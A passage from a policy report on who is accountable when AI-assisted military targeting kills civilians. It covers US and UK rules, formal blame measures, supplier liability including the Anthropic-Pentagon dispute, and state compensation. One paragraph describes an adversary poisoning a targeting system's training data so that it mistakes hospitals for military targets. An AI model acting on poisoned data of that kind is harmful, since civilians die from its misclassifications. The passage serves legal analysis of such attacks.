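The House Armed Services Committee left more of the details to the Pentagon, telling it to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, gave NOTUS a reason for caution about detailed rules: new technology can make a policy outdated within six months. That is a good argument against writing accuracy thresholds for today's models into law, but a weaker one against requiring records or a way to stop an attack, because armies will need those whichever model they use.

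The House passed its bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced that its leaders had released negotiated text on 8 December. The House text of the same day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a draft without a bill number. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers hadn't settled everything. The provisions on human judgement, which the Senate committee's short announcement doesn't mention, will not be binding unless they become law.

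### Geneva, London and Shenzhen

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. In 2019, the participating states adopted the principle of a responsible human chain of command, but they did not settle who in the chain must answer for an attack. The December 2025 draft adds limits on targets, duration and area, but both the draft and the talks as a whole do little to address decision-support systems.

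The expert group behind the draft was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. These conferences decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. A protocol also binds only the states that accept it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that more and more states and organisations are calling for regulation or a ban.

The convention's 1996 protocol on mines and booby traps requires states to train their forces and to punish people who break its rules and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians. A binding protocol on autonomous weapons could copy both duties. But the word "wilfully" would exclude honest mistakes, much as the Rome Statute's requirement of intent does.

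The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI covers more technology than the Geneva draft, because it applies to military AI in general. Besides the training already described, it calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses and for states to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It also places military AI within a responsible human chain of command. But these commitments are not legally binding, and the declaration creates no body to investigate complaints.

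The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is also broader than the American directive, covering AI throughout defence. It requires that human responsibility for each system's outcomes be clearly established and that people who work with a system understand its outputs well enough for their role. Weapons that identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", though the policy accepts that setting limits in advance may be enough. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

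Appointing such an officer would have given investigators someone to ask why staff expected Maven to flag old information, though it wouldn't have corrected the entry on the Minab school. But these are internal policies, so managers and superiors would normally deal with a breach unless it also broke military or criminal law.

The United States and China have made much vaguer commitments. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Minab strike would satisfy Bessent's wording,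 because a senior officer was involved in the decision.

### What happens when someone breaks the rules?

None of the American texts changes the mental element for a war crime. Where the directive refers to intention, it means the commander's plan for the weapon, and its standard is whether the weapon carried out that plan. The law of war determines whether the plan itself was lawful. The texts differ more in what they require on awareness and control.

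| Text | What people must know | What control they must have | What a breach leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | How the weapon works and what it can't do | Limits on time and area, and controls they can switch off | No penalty in the directive, though ordinary military discipline applies |
| NSPM-11 | AI's capabilities and limitations | Monitoring and corrective action | Companies can lose contracts, but there is no set penalty for officers |
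| Senate committee's bill | What the system is doing, from monitoring data | Supervision, intervention and manual control | If it becomes law, pressure on the Pentagon from Congress |
| Political Declaration | The system's limits, and the risk of automation bias | Senior oversight and a way to deactivate the system | Diplomatic criticism |
| British policy | Enough to understand the system's outputs | Defined human control throughout the system's life | Internal discipline |

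The clearest penalty is in NSPM-11, and it applies to companies rather than commanders. The memorandum sets no specific consequence for an officer who repeatedly approves targets without checking them.

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". That leaves out the company that designs the display, as well as the people who maintain the data if they are outside that chain of command.

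Written duties can help to discipline officers even when they carry no penalty, because dereliction of duty is easier to show when an investigator can point to a specific duty that the officer neglected. Such a duty may be hard to find at Minab, because target vetting was optional and it isn't publicly known whether any order required commanders to act on the databases' warnings. A binding maximum age for data would give American investigators a broken rule to cite, as the Israeli army had after the World Central Kitchen strike.

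## How can accountability be divided when many people contributed?

Investigators can discipline someone for breaking a rule, but one broken rule rarely explains a whole strike. The people who contributed to the Minab strike, for example, ranged from database staff to senior officials. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to show that any one of them is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Coco mentions a related "problem of many things", which arises because AI systems also depend on large and varied datasets that no single person controls.

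An enemy may even be one of the contributors. Coco imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who alters the training data of an opponent's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The opponent's forces, unaware of the change, then strike them. If altering the data counts as an "attack", the specialist could be guilty of attacking civilians, much like someone who pulled a trigger.

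### Blame is not a fixed sum

Finding another culprit for a death doesn't by itself reduce everyone else's blame, though people often talk as if each death came with a fixed amount. If three people plan and carry out a killing together, the judge doesn't divide one prison term by three.

Suppose two missile crews, unaware of each other, hit the same house at the same moment, and either missile would have killed the family inside. Each crew is as responsible as it would have been alone. (It is less clear what to say if the house was so solid that it took both missiles, because then each crew did only part of the killing.)

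Other people's actions can still reduce someone's blame by taking away control or knowledge. An analyst has a better excuse if a commander allowed only 20 seconds for the review. But a storm that cut the video link could excuse the analyst just as much, even though nobody would be to blame for it. So a finding that the officer who approved the Minab strike was at fault wouldn't clear the officials who neglected the database. Compensation, by contrast, can be divided among the people who owe it, because a family's financial loss has a total.

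### Measuring responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose measuring a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's choice. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any one supporter could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so each scores 1/6. People whose choices didn't help cause the outcome score 0.

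Now suppose three officers review the strike on the community centre, and all three approve it.

- If any one of them can veto the strike, each could have stopped it alone. So k is 0 and each scores 1.
- If two votes out of three are enough, one colleague would have to change sides before an officer's vote mattered. So k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

The scores add up to 3 under the veto rule and 1.5 under the majority rule, so total responsibility isn't fixed on this measure either.

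Chockler and Halpern define blame as a person's expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed before acting. Suppose one officer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the people loading crates are civilians, and is certain that both colleagues will approve. That officer's degree of blame for killing civilians is 0.1 under the veto rule (0.1 × 1) and 0.05 under the majority rule (0.1 × 1/2). The calculation can also use what the officer should have believed. If the officer had ignored a report that put the chance at 40 percent, the figures would rise to 0.4 and 0.2.

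A person's degree of blame can therefore differ from their degree of responsibility. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Ten analysts who each approve a target with little scrutiny, and with the same chance of being wrong, are in a similar position, even if only one of the strikes kills civilians.

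The lower score under the majority rule is hard to accept as a moral judgement. An officer who carelessly approves a strike doesn't become half as responsible when a second careless colleague makes the vote unanimous. An army could also lower everyone's score by adding approvers, since each voter in a vote of 1,001 to 0 scores only 1/501.

The measure is more useful for designing a review. If every approver would score 1 for a wrongful strike, any one of them could prevent it. Under the majority rule, one officer who notices the flour can't stop the strike without persuading a colleague. Giving each approver a veto therefore protects civilians better and makes it easier to hold each approver to account, although it may stop more lawful strikes.

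### Adding alternatives and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from what else the person could have done. They ask how much more likely the harm was after the chosen action than after an alternative, and then reduce the score if the alternative was costly:

blameworthiness = increase in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost) / N

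The modeller chooses N, and a larger N gives cost less weight as an excuse. Suppose a second check would cut the chance of killing civilians from 10 percent to 2 percent. If its extra cost is 1 and N is 4, approving without the check scores 0.08 × 3/4 = 0.06. The overall score is the highest score across all the alternatives, so it would be higher for an officer who could easily have rejected the target.

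Like Chockler and Halpern, they allow for what the person ought to have believed. Their example is a doctor who was too lazy to read a warning about a drug's side effects. The same reasoning applies to a commander who never opens a test report.

This measure gives a strange result for the three officers. If two votes are enough and each officer is certain that the other two will approve, none of them can change the outcome, so all three score 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a similar problem with fishermen who exhaust a fishery. Each fisherman scores very low because he expects the others to overfish anyway, but the group as a whole scores close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

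The result also supports an analyst's common excuse for approving a bad target, that a replacement would have approved it anyway. If the chance of that was 90 percent, the analyst's score falls to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think such reductions are reasonable, and point out that people can rarely be certain what others would have done. But an analyst who knowingly confirms a family as fighters has done something terrible even if the next analyst would have done the same, so the score can't fully measure moral responsibility.

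They treat intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have had no reason to act had it been going to happen anyway. Like the doctrine of double effect, this test implies that a commander who bombs an arms store intends to destroy it but not to kill the family next door.

The simple test of intention can fail when a person has two motives. Someone who plants a bomb to kill two enemies might still plant it if either one was going to die anyway, so the test would imply that the bomber intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest *set* of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if all of them were going to happen anyway. Here the set contains both deaths, so the bomber intended both. By the same test, a commander who bombs a building partly to destroy weapons and partly to terrorise the neighbours intends the terror too.

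They accept that whether a commander intended an outcome depends on how the modeller describes it. If the model includes "the man at these coordinates dies", a commander who misidentifies a farmer intended that outcome. If it instead includes "a civilian dies", the commander did not intend it. In a war crimes trial, the law has to settle which description matters, because the mathematics doesn't.

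### What the numbers leave out

Neither measure depends on rank. A general and a junior analyst who can each veto a strike have the same degree of responsibility, although only the general has a duty to supervise the review. The general may also have chosen the voting rule and the time limit. If the modeller includes only the three votes, whoever set the time limit gets no score. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measure leaves out intentions and alternatives, which moral judgements need.

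The table below applies the report's three factors to the main roles. Each row describes one possible combination, and several rows could apply to the same strike.

| Role | What they intended or knew | What they knew about others, and told them | What they controlled | Accountability this supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Saw children on the video | Knew when to refuse a target | Could reject the target | Prosecution for a war crime |
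| Operator | Trusted a wrong label | Had never learned the error rate | Had 20 seconds and no other evidence | Retraining, and an inquiry into whoever designed the review |
| Approving commander | Knew the data might be out of date | Knew that staff were skipping checks | Could postpone the strike | Removal from command, perhaps a charge of dereliction, and a war crimes charge where recklessness is enough |
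| Senior policy-maker | Knew that faster targeting would mean more mistakes | Received reports of mistakes and didn't act | Set the pace, staffing and rules | Questions from the legislature, and dismissal |
| Developer | Knew about a serious fault | Didn't warn users | Could fix the fault or disclose it | Contract penalties, and a fraud charge if the developer lied about tests |
| Procurement officer | Didn't read the test results | Didn't pass on the system's limits | Could reject the system or attach conditions | Reprimand or loss of post |

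Developers and procurement officers have users rather than subordinates, which is another weakness of the "digital subordinates" proposal. Awareness of others therefore applies more loosely to them than to a commander, but it is still a useful test because they often know about faults that nobody in the field could discover.

### When are developers and suppliers liable?

A developer could commit a war crime directly by rigging a system to attack civilians. A more likely charge is aiding a crime that somebody else commits. According to Coco, case law from the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and from similar tribunals, requires the help to have had a substantial effect on the crime. The help can come long before the crime and from far away, and the helper needn't have agreed on a plan with anyone. An engineer could therefore be guilty of aiding an attack that takes place on another continent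 two years after they wrote the code.

The main obstacle to holding an engineer criminally liable is the engineer's state of mind. Coco imagines an intelligence officer who oversees the development of a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer recognises the system's biases and how the government could misuse them, and the government then uses the system to detain people. A court that requires only knowledge of assisting a crime might convict the officer, but the ICC might not, because it requires that the officer acted for the purpose of assisting the crime. An ordinary supplier of targeting software is less likely to be guilty than this officer, because it can know that its product makes mistakes without knowing that a customer will use it to commit crimes.

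Victims might sue the company instead, but Coco notes that the makers of autonomous weapons don't usually owe a legal duty of care to the people those weapons might harm. American law may also bar such suits. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the law shielded both from claims arising from combat.

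Even outside combat, American military contractors have a defence that the Supreme Court recognised in 1988. A contractor can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of. The warning requirement gives companies a reason to disclose faults, though the warning may never reach the analyst who needs it.

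### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to prevent harm by limiting what customers may do with its product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to a judge's summary in the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the company kept the bans because Claude wasn't ready for safe use in either role.

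On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days. The company refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Officials pointed to Anthropic's ability to change the model, and to an episode in which one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. They feared the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

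Two courts reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She called the government's supporting record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

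On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage, not a contractor's honest enforcement of openly stated limits.

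The war with Iran also affected the case. When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, it gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request still seemed to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

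There are good reasons to let suppliers set limits. A developer may know a model's faults better than any commander, and a ban on uses the model isn't ready for works like a positive control measure. A company that thinks its product is unsafe for a task and sells it for that task anyway shares responsibility for the results.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes the opposite case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This concern is serious if the supplier might change the product without warning during an operation, but much weaker for a limit both sides agreed in advance, because commanders can plan around it or buy from someone else. The majority worried that Anthropic retrains Claude for each new version, and this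 retraining makes the two cases harder to separate. Testing each version before deployment, and keeping the old one until the new one passes, would solve part of that problem.

Limits like Anthropic's also cover only some of the ways AI can contribute to a wrongful death. A ban on autonomous warfare wouldn't have prevented the Minab strike, because a senior officer reportedly approved it.

A supplier may also face conflicting pressures. Its staff risk criminal liability if they knowingly keep software running for a unit that deliberately attacks civilians, but under the June White House memorandum, agencies must not let companies disable systems on which troops depend. The company could still report the crimes or refuse new work. A sensible contract would specify whom the company should tell and allow it to withdraw support if nobody acts.

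### What remains when nobody is to blame?

The state may be responsible even when everybody took reasonable care, or when investigators can't prove otherwise. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. Victims don't need to show which officer was at fault or that anyone intended the harm. If several small failures meant that an army didn't do what was feasible to verify a target, the state can have broken the law even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

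State responsibility suits the problem of many hands well, but it is hard to enforce. Victims usually can't bring a case themselves. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and in 2012 it ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing Italian victims of Nazi crimes to sue Germany in Italian courts. State responsibility also requires a violation, so a reasonable mistake may leave the victims without a remedy.

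States sometimes pay without admitting legal liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner. After the Kunduz strike it offered about $6,000 for each person killed. The difference suggests payments depend heavily on who the victims are and whether a government takes up their case.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed requiring states to pay compensation for "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which a person can owe compensation without having committed a crime. In 2016 she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she proposed a broader system in which states would pay for civilian harm from both unlawful and lawful acts in war. The broader system would cover decision-support systems and honest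 mistakes. It would also remove an incentive that the narrower one could create for armies to choose older weapons that kill more civilians but cost less in compensation.

One objection to Crootof's proposal is that rich states could treat the payments as a price for killing civilians. The risk is greater if payment replaces criminal investigation, so the two should remain separate. States would also have to agree to the system, and those that fight most often have the least reason to do so. Claims would be hard to verify in a war zone, although a fund with fixed payments and a low standard of proof could help. The proposal gives a good answer to who should pay the victims, but it doesn't identify the person who should have checked the target.

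Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, could apply to companies as well as states. Coco discusses Christine Carpenter's proposal to apply it to AI-enabled attacks that are "ultrahazardous", judged partly by the size of the risk and whether reasonable care could remove it. Strict liability is easier to defend as a basis for compensation than for prison sentences, because a manufacturer can spread the cost through its prices and has a reason to make the product safer. But the company doesn't choose the targets or maintain the military's records. If the government is the only customer, it will probably end up paying through higher prices, so making the state liable directly would be simpler.

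Careless individuals can still face administrative discipline. The US Navy removes captains after collisions even when their own part in the failure was small. A policy like this encourages commanders to look for problems early, but it is unfair to officers who did everything they reasonably could, and it gives others a reason to hide near misses.

Air force accident investigations offer a partial solution. The US Air Force runs a safety investigation, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal investigation that can lead to discipline. An army could do the same after a mistaken strike, so that analysts could explain what went wrong without risking their careers. The state could also compensate the victims' families before either investigation finishes, because their loss doesn't depend on which officer was at fault.
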